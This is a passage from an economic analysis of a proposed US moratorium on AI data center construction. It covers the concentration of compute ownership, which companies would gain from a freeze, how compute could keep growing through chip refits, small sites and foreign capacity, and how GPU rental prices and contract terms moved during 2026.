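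If a freeze fixed ownership at the shares of late 2025, the index would stay near 1,300. Without a freeze, it would rise if the recent trend continued. The hyperscalers' combined share grew by 8 percentage points in seven quarters, or about 4.6 points a year. Two more years at that pace would bring their share to about 80 percent. If the five companies kept their relative sizes, the index would then be about 1,600, and it would pass 1,800 in early 2029. On this measure, supporters of a freeze are right that unrestricted building has been concentrating ownership.

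Companies outside the five hyperscalers could own more compute even if their share of the world total fell. They owned about 5.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the world total doubled in each of the next two years and their share fell to 20 percent, they would own about 16 million. If the total tripled each year and their share fell to the same level, they would own about 35 million. A freeze would protect their share but prevent most of that growth.

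The trend may also be weakening. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the hyperscalers, whose share of its data center revenue fell to slightly over half. Anthropic has begun buying TPUs instead of renting them from Google, and Epoch AI expects it to take 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026.

### Who is building the next data centers

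Most of the money for new AI compute still comes from the companies that own the most. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have told investors to expect in 2026 and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. The institute's newsletter forecasts that total AI capital spending will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. The four companies' spending is almost three-quarters of that, compared with the 66 percent of AI compute they owned at the end of 2025. This somewhat overstates their share of AI spending, because they also buy warehouses and ordinary servers, but it gives no sign that their share of compute is about to shrink much.

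The five hyperscalers have committed to spend much more after 2026. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Bloomberg compiled, puts their future commitments at more than $3 trillion, including $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for more than $1 trillion of the total, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier. The figures are only roughly comparable because they include some consumer hardware at Meta and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon, and because some of the contracts run for decades.

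CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, expects to spend $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026 and double its power capacity from 850 megawatts to about 1.7 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so its AI compute would somewhat more than double. That would keep its share of the world's AI compute roughly steady if the total grows two- to threefold. The other neoclouds are much smaller, and CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen in the United States and Europe combined.

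New owners could gain the most from a group of very large projects, many outside the United States. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists up to 600,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, 260,000 Nvidia chips of the same Blackwell generation for a national program in South Korea, and 200,000 GB300s that the neocloud Nscale would supply to Microsoft. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, HUMAIN alone would have 1.5 million H100e, more than Oracle had at the end of 2025. But these plans may not materialize. Across the index's GB200 and GB300 projects, owners had switched on about 100,000 chips by July 2026, were installing another 309,000, and had only announced the remaining 1.66 million.

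Foreign projects depend on American chips, so the export ban in S. 4214 would stop them unless their governments passed comparable laws. A freeze that included the export ban would therefore block some of the projects most likely to reduce the hyperscalers' share. A ban on American construction alone would not directly stop those projects. They could continue while American building stopped, and ownership would gradually spread to other countries.

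Among companies that use AI compute, building as planned would favor OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two developers start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, grow a third faster than the total each year, and double their share in two and a half years. Use of compute could therefore become more concentrated even if no cloud company gained on the others.

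### Which companies would come out ahead

An owner gains from a freeze if the extra revenue from raising prices on the chips it can reprice exceeds the profit it loses on the chips it can no longer add. Suppose AI compute would have doubled or tripled in a year, but a freeze stops all growth. The average owner then loses one or two planned chips for each chip it already has. If the rental price would have been $2 an hour without the freeze and the elasticity of demand is 2, the freeze raises the price by $0.83 if compute would have doubled and by $1.46 if it would have tripled.

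With those numbers, an average owner that expected to earn 50 cents an hour on each new chip gains only if it can reprice at least 60 to 70 percent of its existing chips. If it expected to earn 85 cents, it loses even if none of its chips are under contract. If the elasticity is 1, the price rises by $2 to $4, and an owner expecting 50 cents needs to reprice only a quarter of its chips. The average owner could therefore easily gain or lose.

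Comparing a company's planned expansion with its existing stock helps show whether it would be likely to gain or lose from a freeze. The table lists each company's planned spending for 2026 alongside the chips it owned at the end of 2025. Where a company gave a spending range, the table uses the midpoint.

| Company | 2026 capital spending | Spending per H100e already owned |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $30–35 billion | $38,000 |
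| Google | $195–205 billion | $40,000 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $49,000 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $62,000 |
| Amazon | $220 billion | $88,000 |

These ratios are rough. Amazon's total includes its retail business. Counting only its cloud division, which made up about two-thirds of the company's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, would lower its ratio to about $57,000. Google probably gets more compute for its money because it designs its own chips, so it may be expanding faster than its ratio suggests.

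**Google** is the hyperscaler most likely to gain, with the largest stock and the lowest ratio of the four. If it could reprice the half of its AI compute that goes to the cloud business, a $1 rise in the hourly price would bring in about $17.5 billion a year at 80 percent use. Chips that serve its own products would bring in no extra rent, though competitors that rent would face higher costs. The risk for Google is its $924 billion in purchase commitments, which could leave it paying for chips and energy it could not use. Losing a twentieth of that sum would cancel more than two years of the gain. Whether a freeze would release Google from those purchases depends on contracts that are not public.

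**Microsoft** has the second-largest stock, but it also rents some of its compute from neoclouds, and it cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. **Amazon** probably has more to lose. Its management expects the cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which would be difficult with a fixed number of data centers.

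**Meta** owns more than 2 million H100e but has mostly used them for its own products and AI models. MTS Live, a newsletter, reports that Meta is working on a business called Meta Compute that might compete with Microsoft's cloud. Until Meta rents out many chips, higher rental prices bring it little income and raise the cost of the compute it rents from other companies.

Meta is also counting on buildings that don't exist yet. 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that Meta agreed to rent Hyperion, a giant data center in Louisiana, for four years from 2029, with options to extend to 20 years. Meta also promised to compensate bondholders if it leaves early. By June 2026, it owed $347 billion on leases that had not begun, including Hyperion's. A freeze that stopped work on those sites would hurt Meta and the outside investors paying for them.

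**Oracle** is unlikely to gain much from a freeze. It has a small stock of AI compute for a hyperscaler and leases its buildings. It is spending more cash than it takes in, expects to do so until 2028, and plans to cover some of the early cost of projects with customers' advance payments and suppliers' credit. Its largest cloud customer, OpenAI, reportedly rents mostly on long contracts. Oracle would have to wait for those contracts to end before charging more, and its unfinished projects would bring in nothing in the meantime.

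**CoreWeave** has the lowest ratio in the table, but it also supplies OpenAI, so much of its capacity may be under long contracts. Its position would improve as those contracts expired. A younger neocloud with few chips running and a large order on the way would fare much worse. IREN, for example, has announced an order for 50,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. If a freeze began before IREN had data halls with enough power for them, it might have to sell the chips to a company that did.

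**OpenAI** owns almost no compute whose price it could raise. Air Street Press counts 26 gigawatts of compute in OpenAI's signed deals, nearly 14 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Its existing contracts would protect it for a time, but most of the 26 gigawatts would need new buildings. **Anthropic** is in a similar position, with at least 6 gigawatts under contract compared with about 1.4 gigawatts in use at the end of 2025.

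The timing of a freeze could change Anthropic's position. It has ordered $21 billion of TPUs, and its supplier Broadcom has described a 2026 rollout of 1 gigawatt, or about 1.4 million H100e. If those chips were running before a freeze began, Anthropic would enter it with more AI compute than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. If the chips did not yet have a data center to run in, Anthropic would have paid for hardware it could not use. Timing matters in the same way for SpaceX's expansion of Colossus 2.

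### What the companies' behavior reveals

The hyperscalers' trade body opposes a moratorium, even though the entrenchment claim implies the hyperscalers would profit from one. The companies have told investors they intend to build faster. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the expansion "a once in a lifetime opportunity". Google expects its capital spending to rise significantly in 2027, and Meta's finance chief expects to keep investing heavily.

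The building plans alone don't show that these companies would dislike a freeze. Each may be expanding because its competitors are, even though all of them would earn more if everyone built less. In the earlier example with two owners, each builds 3 million chips and earns $9 million an hour after costs. If both stopped at 2.25 million, each would earn about $10.1 million an hour. Neither would stop alone, because the other could keep building and take its customers, but a law could stop both at once.

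Opposing such a law is therefore better evidence than building, but companies have reasons to oppose S. 4214 that are unrelated to the price of compute. Its conditions for ending the moratorium, such as federal approval of AI products, could cost large developers a great deal, so a company might oppose the bill even if it would welcome a pause in construction. A trade association's position also may not match each member's private preference.

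The lobbying record is not specific enough to show which companies expect to gain or lose from a freeze. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI have spent tens of millions of dollars fighting AI regulation, but AI regulation covers far more than construction. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have made voluntary promises to the communities around their data centers, such as Microsoft's promise to keep its data centers from raising electricity prices. Amazon's cloud division and Google had made no equivalent pledges by April 2026. Companies that want permission to keep building have reason to make such promises, but a company that expected to gain from a freeze might also make them to protect its reputation.

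Share prices could provide better evidence, as they did for Europe's carbon market, but no published study appears to have measured how they respond to news about data center moratoriums. Such a study would be difficult while investors think a national freeze is unlikely. Even if a freeze would raise a company's value by 20 percent, news that raised the chance of one by one percentage point should lift its shares by only 0.2 percent, too little to distinguish from normal daily movement.

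A larger rise would also be hard to interpret. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Shareholders who think the companies are overspending might welcome a freeze because it would stop the overspending, even if they didn't expect compute prices to rise.

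## How compute could still grow inside a freeze

A construction freeze fixes the number of data centers and, in practice, the power they can draw, but the amount of computing they do with that power can still grow. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that leading AI chips do about 40 percent more computation per watt each year. An owner that can replace old chips with new ones can therefore keep adding compute without building new data centers.

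### Refitting a 100-megawatt site

A 100-megawatt data center full of H100s holds about 60,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* calculates that 400 megawatts can run just under 30,000 eight-chip servers and the network between them. Those servers use the H200, a later version of the H100 whose servers draw the same power.

Now suppose the owner replaces the existing chips with Rubins, Nvidia's newest chip. Nvidia says a site can hold up to 400 Rubins per megawatt if it is designed around software that moves unused power between racks every few seconds. That is up to 40 percent more than it could hold with the chips at their highest power setting, which implies about 286 per megawatt without the software.

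The H100e compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates a Rubin at 17.5 petaFLOPS, or 17.5 million billion operations a second. An H100 reaches about 2 petaFLOPS, so one Rubin is worth about 8.8 H100e. Both speeds exclude "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists almost 4 petaFLOPS because it includes sparsity.

| 100-megawatt site | Chips | H100e | Multiple of the original |
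|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1.0 |
| Rubin, highest power setting | 28,600 | 253,000 | 4.2 |
| Rubin, site designed for the power software | 40,000 | 354,000 | 5.9 |

In the Rubin rows, cooling and other overheads are assumed to add only 10 percent to the power the computers use. Epoch AI assumes 40 percent at peak for large AI data centers. With a 40 percent overhead both before and after the refit, the building's compute grows to about 3.5 times its original level at the highest power setting. Over the four years since the H100's release, that is about 37 percent a year, close to the long-run trend.

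Raw speed may understate the gain for companies that mainly run finished models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Running a model depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, neither of which is measured in H100e.

Cooling is the main obstacle to a refit. Nvidia puts 72 Rubins in one rack, and its chips-per-megawatt figures imply that each rack, with its share of the network, needs about 165 to 230 kilowatts. *Power, Cooling & Energy*, a teaching text, puts the limit for air cooling at about 40 to 50 kilowatts per rack. A rack of four H100 servers stays within that limit. To install Rubins, the owner of an air-cooled hall would have to add pipes, pumps and heavier electrical equipment. Floor space would not be a problem, because 400 to 560 Rubin racks would replace nearly 1,900 racks of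 H100s. A freeze that allows new chips but bans building work could still block the refit by preventing the plumbing work.

Halls built for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, already have liquid cooling, and Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on AI hardware, writes that Rubin uses the same rack design as Blackwell's B200. Refitting these halls would bring a smaller gain than in the H100 example. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts Rubin's 8-bit speed at roughly 3.5 times that of the Blackwell GB200, but a Rubin rack draws 1.4 to 1.9 times as much power as a 120-kilowatt Blackwell rack. The same power supply would therefore yield about 1.8 to 2.6 times as much compute. Because much of the existing stock is recent, refitting all of it would yield less than the H100 example suggests.

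Even these halls may not be able to support later chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* reports that Nvidia plans racks of up to 600 kilowatts for the second half of 2027.

### If the law allows new chips

Once owners have replaced their oldest chips, compute on a fixed power supply can grow only as fast as chips become more efficient. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, compute roughly doubles in two years. Without a freeze, compute that doubled every year would quadruple in that time. By the earlier price formula, with a demand elasticity of 2, the freeze then raises the price of compute by 43 percent after two years. If compute could not grow at all during the freeze, the price would be 100 percent higher than without one.

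Renters are therefore better off if owners can replace chips, but they also become more dependent on those owners. A company with 1 gigawatt of H100s could replace them with Rubins and go from 600,000 H100e to about 2.5 million without a new building. A newcomer could order the same chips but would have nowhere to run them.

Secondhand chips would not help the newcomer much either. Refitting one 100-megawatt site frees 60,000 H100s, which might sell cheaply. But Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that the buyer of a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and the expertise to run it. The newcomer can't get the power or cooling under a freeze.

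Owners would have good reason to refit quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a new AI data center pays for itself in about a year at on-demand rental prices, though with a considerable margin of error. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* puts server racks at 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a data center, with the rest going to land, power, cooling and other items. A refit avoids much of the non-rack cost, although the owner gives up the income from the old chips. Even an owner that expected the freeze to last only two years might refit.

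Kshirsagar argues in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that better chips tend to help incumbents, because a company with locked-in customers can expand what it offers just by replacing its old chips. That argument is about a market where anyone can build data centers, and it is stronger under a freeze. Among the incumbents, Google has an extra advantage because it designs its own replacement chips.

### If the law bans new chips

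S. 4214 bans "upgrading" without defining it, so it might forbid these refits. The AI Now Institute, which supports a moratorium, says the bill covers new construction "or updates". Replacing a failed H100 with another H100 looks more like a repair than an upgrade, but the bill doesn't mention repairs.

How long chips last determines how fast the stock would shrink under such a ban. Kshirsagar puts their useful life at one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect and the arrival of faster chips. Goedecke traced the architect's claim to a social media post by a pseudonymous investor. The post quoted an interview that probably came from a service that pays insiders to answer questions.

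*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) shows that another common figure, a 9 percent annual failure rate for H100s, comes from a misreading of Meta's account of a 54-day training run. Meta counted 220 interruptions caused by GPUs or their memory among 16,384 chips, but most memory errors need only a restart, not a new chip.

Actual replacement rates are much lower. Zeoli reports that on Delta, a research cluster, operators replaced 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. Those rates are based on only six replacements, about two of them H100s. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) describes Delta as running a mix of scientific and AI work, which may be easier on chips than constant AI training. On an older supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 27,756 Nvidia V100s ran at over 80 percent utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4 percent ever had a serious memory error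 of the kind Zeoli counts.

Cooling strongly affects how long GPUs last. Goedecke cites a study of Titan, an earlier Oak Ridge machine whose cold air came from below. In the bottom section, over 95 percent of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90 percent in the lowest positions and just over 60 percent in the highest. Judging by these records, if owners could not replace failed chips, the stock would shrink by about 1 percent a year in good conditions and 8 percent in poor ones. Breakage would therefore take many years to erode the owners' advantage under an upgrade ban.

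Companies usually retire chips because better ones are available. Epoch AI found that, across five chip designs, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Under an upgrade ban, American developers would have to keep training on old chips, so those chips would hold their value longer. Power shortages already have a similar effect. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch.

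An upgrade ban would therefore stop owners from pulling further ahead in compute, but it might not reduce their income. In the earlier price formula, price is proportional to s^(−1/e), where s is supply growth and e is the elasticity of demand. Owners' total rental income is price times quantity, so it is proportional to

s × s^(−1/e) = s^(1 − 1/e)

Suppose replacing chips doubles compute over two years. If e, the price elasticity of demand for compute, is 2, owners' income is about 40 percent higher than it would be without replacement. If e is 1, income is the same, and if e is 0.5, it is half as much. Owners also have to pay for the new chips, so when e is 1 or less, they earn more as a group if the law bans upgrades, even though each would like to be the only company allowed to upgrade. A ban hurts renters whatever the value of e, because they get less compute at a higher price.

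A ban on installing new chips would also change which owners gain from a freeze. A company that had just filled its data centers with Rubin chips would have several times as much compute per megawatt as one with H100s until the freeze ended. A landlord whose data hall had power but no racks could see it lose nearly all its value, because installing the first racks might count as construction. If the law allowed new chips, the same hall would be among the most valuable property in the industry.

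Limits on server upgrades would be harder to enforce than limits on new buildings, because technicians replace servers indoors. The U.S. Senate bill lets the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, conduct inspections and make future permits conditional on compliance, but it sets no fine for an illegal upgrade.

### Small sites, conversions and purchases

A 19-megawatt building would fall below the bill's hardware threshold. It could hold 5,400 to 7,600 Rubin chips, equivalent to about 48,000 to 67,000 H100s. That is roughly as much compute as a 100-megawatt site filled with H100s. A limit set in megawatts allows more compute with each generation of chips. The bill's "at scale" test could still cover a small site.

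A freeze with only a megawatt threshold would help entrants more, because one small building costs far less than a campus and is large enough to run models for customers. Training a frontier model across many such buildings is harder. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* illustrates a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. If a freeze ruled out those campuses, the companies with enough money and engineers to link many sites would mostly be incumbents.

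Companies could add AI compute by converting existing sites. Ordinary data centers already have power, and many are air-cooled. An owner could install one or two secondhand H100 servers in each rack without liquid cooling. Bitcoin miners also have large power connections, and Hashrate Index, a mining publication, describes some of them as building or considering AI data centers. Conversion could therefore bring in new owners, though hyperscalers could also move ordinary cloud work out of their own halls to make room for AI. S. 4214 would probably block most conversions, because a converted site would become an AI data center once someone ran models there at scale.

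Companies with large campuses can also add equipment outside their buildings. PC Gamer reports that Meta has put server racks in tents next to existing facilities. A law against new buildings might not cover tents, but S. 4214's broader definition probably would. Only a company that already has a site with spare power can do this.

**Purchases and leases.** A newcomer can buy or lease an existing site, but the owner will charge more because sites are scarce. A 100-megawatt site refitted at the highest power setting has about 253,000 H100e. If each earns an extra $1 an hour and is in use 80 percent of the time, the site brings in about $1.8 billion more a year. A buyer would have to pay for most of that extra income up front, as with taxi medallions.

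Incumbents can usually borrow at lower interest rates, and they have an extra reason to buy a site because doing so keeps it from a rival. An entrant can outbid them only if it expects to earn much more from each chip. Leasing compute for a short period is easier than buying a site. In *Data center moratoriums are sweeping the nation* (Crimmins, 2026), Wannie Park, whose company Pado AI sells energy software to data centers, says neoclouds are a good temporary solution for companies short of compute, though probably not at the best price.

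### Better software

Better software is the option most open to entrants, because a company that rents chips can use it without owning a site. A developer that gets twice as much work from each chip needs to rent half as many hours for the same job. Installing better software would also be hard to call an upgrade to a data center under S. 4214, which covers physical items.

Analysts at Alpine Macro estimate that software can make the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was when new (Fortune, 2025). That is 15 to 25 percent a year, slower than the gains from replacing chips. Software for a new model can improve much faster at first. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that performance per watt on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 rose by up to five times in a month. Early gains from tuning software for one model are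 a poor guide to what engineers could get from a whole fleet year after year.

Owners benefit from the same improvements, and large developers can keep their best techniques secret. But a small company that uses freely available software gets much of the gain without outbidding anyone for a data center.

### Capacity abroad

The largest American owners can also build in other countries. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Crimmins that companies blocked in some states would build in others, or in Canada or Mexico. Hyperscalers can do this more easily than startups because they already have money, customers and chip orders. Foreign governments and companies could also enter the market. Nvidia is working with Noetra, a Japanese company, on a national project with 27,500 Rubins, or about 243,000 H100e.

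Foreign supply limits how far American prices can rise, because many AI models can run in distant data centers. Customers will not pay much more at home than abroad unless they need fast responses or must keep data in the country. Epoch AI's import estimates put 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent elsewhere. If American compute stayed fixed and the 18 percent doubled every year, total supply outside China would rise by 20 percent after one year and 140 percent after three. Foreign supply could therefore greatly reduce a shortage that lasted several years, though it would do little about a brief one. S. 4214's export clause would bar chip exports to any country without comparable laws, including exports to American companies' own data centers. Enforcement would be difficult, because TSMC makes nearly all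 leading AI chips in Taiwan, and a chip shipped from there to Malaysia never enters the United States. Even with the bill's ban on re-exports, American officials would need cooperation abroad. Smugglers already evade the existing controls on China. Epoch AI estimates that they brought in about 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, which was about a third of China's compute but only around 3 percent of the world's. Smuggling on that scale would barely lower American prices.

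## What compute scarcity has done to prices

Rents for AI chips rose sharply in 2026, although no national law stopped anyone from building data centers. Demand grew faster than companies could install chips. The year shows how prices and contracts change when compute is scarce, but memory, chips and credit also became scarce or expensive, and a construction freeze would not directly affect those.

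### How the indexes measure rent

Cloud companies negotiate most rentals privately, so there is no single GPU-hour price. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), most of the market is contracts of six months or longer, at prices the parties rarely post. SemiAnalysis therefore surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about one-year H100 contracts. It also publishes a composite index, an hourly average of prices from many sellers. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives hyperscalers more weight in this average than neoclouds and online marketplaces.

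Silicon Data, a pricing firm, publishes a daily index for each major chip. Ornn, which runs a market in compute contracts, bases its prices on completed rentals. Platts, the S&P Global division best known for oil and gas prices, started a series on December 1, 2026, too late to record the rise in prices during 2026. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists sixteen daily prices in the Platts series, covering four Nvidia chips, two kinds of service (on-demand and interruptible) and two units (dollars per GPU-hour and dollars per million tokens of output). Interruptible rentals cost less because the owner can take the chip back at short notice.

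### H100 and B200 rents

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. SemiAnalysis' composite H100 price had fallen from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 in late 2025, and most observers expected the newer Blackwell chips to push it lower still.

The composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 in those months. Sellers of on-demand capacity usually post a fixed price and change it only occasionally, so extra demand first reduces the number of idle machines. From February, SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out, a shortage that the composite did not reflect.

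Later readings come from other indexes, so they do not continue the same series. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 an hour for completed neocloud rentals in mid-October. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* showed the H100 at $3.10 on November 21.

Rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose much faster, from about $2.75 an hour in February to $4.08 in April. Silicon Data put them at $6.94 on November 21. If these figures are comparable, rents reached about two and a half times their February level in nine months.

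That increase overstates how much more expensive computing became, because the B200 was initially underpriced relative to the H100. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, yet early in the year the two rented for similar amounts. By November the B200 cost 2.2 times as much to rent, so renters paid nearly the same for a unit of compute on either chip.

In early December, indexes put the price of renting a B200 at between $6.62 and $8.92 an hour. October prices for the H100 help explain such a gap. Completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price in a sample of 36 listings was $3.53, or 29 percent more. Advertised prices include offers that nobody accepted. The index of completed rentals also gave more weight to large rentals, whose buyers can often negotiate discounts.

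A price index also depends on how it weights different sellers. Suppose neoclouds charge $6.50 an hour for a B200 and hyperscalers charge $9.50. An index that gives neoclouds 90 percent of the weight comes out at $6.80, and one that weights the two groups equally comes out at $8.00. A study of a freeze would need to use the same index throughout, because switching between these two could create or hide a price change of 15 to 18 percent.

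There were also signs by late November that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Brokers suggest in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that some AI startups had committed to more capacity than they could use. In *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, Parekh (2026) reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour and that Anthropic handed chips back. Parekh also expects new limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to free some capacity for American developers.

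In the week to November 28, the implied rental price of the B200 rose while that of the B300, a faster Blackwell chip, fell (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

### Contract terms

Owners also became choosier about whom they served and for how long. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s to rent, a small order for an AI developer, and half the providers it asked had none available. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Renters with on-demand machines refused to give them up, and some sublet parts of their clusters.

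Before late 2025, neoclouds competed to keep their chips busy. Once chips were scarce, neoclouds could ask for larger prepayments and longer contracts, and could pick start and end dates that suited them. Some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. In the spring CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Can Raise Prices Twice in Three Months* reports a further rise of 25 percent in July and another of 10 percent after that. Renting a chip subject to all three increases would cost 65 percent more.

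Terms were still strict in December. Stevens (2026), in *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*, quotes Aran Khanna, chief executive of Archera, as saying that customers must commit for two years and pay 25 to 30 percent upfront to get a B300. Archera sells insurance on such commitments, so Khanna has a reason to stress the burden, but SemiAnalysis also treats a 25 percent prepayment as typical for H100 contracts. At Silicon Data's November price of $7.59 an hour, 64 B300s cost $8.5 million over two years, with $2.1 million to $2.6 million due at the start, a burden that an index of hourly prices does not capture.

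Customers who commit for longer generally pay less per hour. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data center companies earn per megawatt under contracts of different lengths. The last column below converts those figures to hourly prices, assuming that each megawatt supports 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, as SemiAnalysis' figures imply, and that all of them are rented around the clock.

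| Length of commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Approximate price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| 3 years | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| 5 years | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.45 |

Spread over five years, construction costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year. The cheapest five-year contract roughly covers that, while the short contracts bring in about four times as much. Most of the difference is probably scarcity rent, though some compensates the owner for the risk that prices will fall. A company that signed a five-year contract before the shortage got a price that may no longer be available.

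### The forward curve for November

A forward curve shows the prices that current contracts imply for future dates. Suppose a three-month rental costs $4.00 an hour and a twelve-month rental costs $3.00. Anyone who signs the longer contract is in effect accepting a price of about $2.67 an hour for the last nine months, or (12 × $3.00 − 3 × $4.00) ÷ 9.

Silicon Data launched a forward curve for GPU rents in spring 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as the industry's "collective expectation" of future on-demand prices. Forward prices implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 an hour in November 2026. The actual price was $7.21, 84 percent higher.

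Some of that gap may reflect a discount for reduced risk rather than a forecasting error. A chip owner may accept a forward price below what it expects to earn by renting month to month, because a year-long contract avoids the risk of an empty data center. But SiliconANGLE also notes that some companies were already paying more than the on-demand rate to secure chips for later, which would raise the forward price. The simplest explanation for most of the gap is that buyers and sellers expected new Blackwell capacity to catch up with demand, and it did not.

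Customers who locked in a price of about $3.91 an hour gained about $3.30 an hour at their suppliers' expense. Traders' expectations were wrong by nearly a factor of two even without a freeze, so it is also hard to judge a freeze by comparing later prices with those expectations.

### Why output became cheaper as chips became dearer

AI developers usually charge for a model's output by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price per token fell 39 percent from October to November. Customers used 79 percent more tokens but spent only 8 percent more. In the same month, the rents neoclouds charge for Nvidia chips rose 4.4 percent for the A100, 6.7 percent for the H100 and 10.9 percent for the B200.

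A developer's chip cost per token depends on how many tokens each chip produces:

chip cost per million tokens = hourly rent / millions of tokens per hour

The cost of generating tokens can fall even when chip rents rise. If a chip rents for $6.00 an hour and produces 10 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $0.60. If the rent rises 10.9 percent to $6.65, but the developer switches to a smaller model that produces 20 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost $0.33.

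The average price can also fall without any model becoming cheaper. If customers buy 10 million tokens from a model priced at $5.00 per million and 90 million from one priced at $0.10, they pay an average of $0.59 per million. If their use then grows by 79 percent and all the growth goes to the cheaper model, the average falls 37 percent to $0.37 while total spending rises 13 percent, close to what happened in November.

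Some of the decline in token prices seems to have come from customers switching to cheaper models. EconoTimes notes higher use of Tencent's Hy4 Flash and a Flash version of DeepSeek V4.1. Silicon Data's token index, which fell from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens in the week to November 21, drops when customers switch to cheaper models as well as when prices are cut. But *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) also points to price cuts, as OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers.

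Phillips argues that the gap between rising costs and falling prices makes lasting profits unlikely soon. The pressure is greatest on developers that rent chips at current prices, while those with their own chips or an old fixed-price contract can keep cutting prices for longer. Low token prices during a freeze would therefore not prove that the freeze was harmless, because companies that rent chips and sell output could be losing money on every sale.

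### What caused the rise

Demand was the largest visible cause. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion one quarter later. Video generation and AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, used far more tokens than ordinary chat.

Memory was scarce at the same time. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of server memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data center operators delayed or abandoned their plans. By November, the price of one common type of memory was still rising, while flash storage prices fell for a third month.

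The chips themselves also became more expensive. Insider Monkey's *Nvidia's GPU Price Hikes Look Bad for CoreWeave* cites reports that prices rose roughly 17 percent. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. At 480 chips per megawatt, that is roughly $104,000 per chip. If servers make up 50 to 70 percent of that cost, as Goedecke estimates, and the full server price rose 17 percent, the increase would add 20 to 28 cents per chip per hour over five years.

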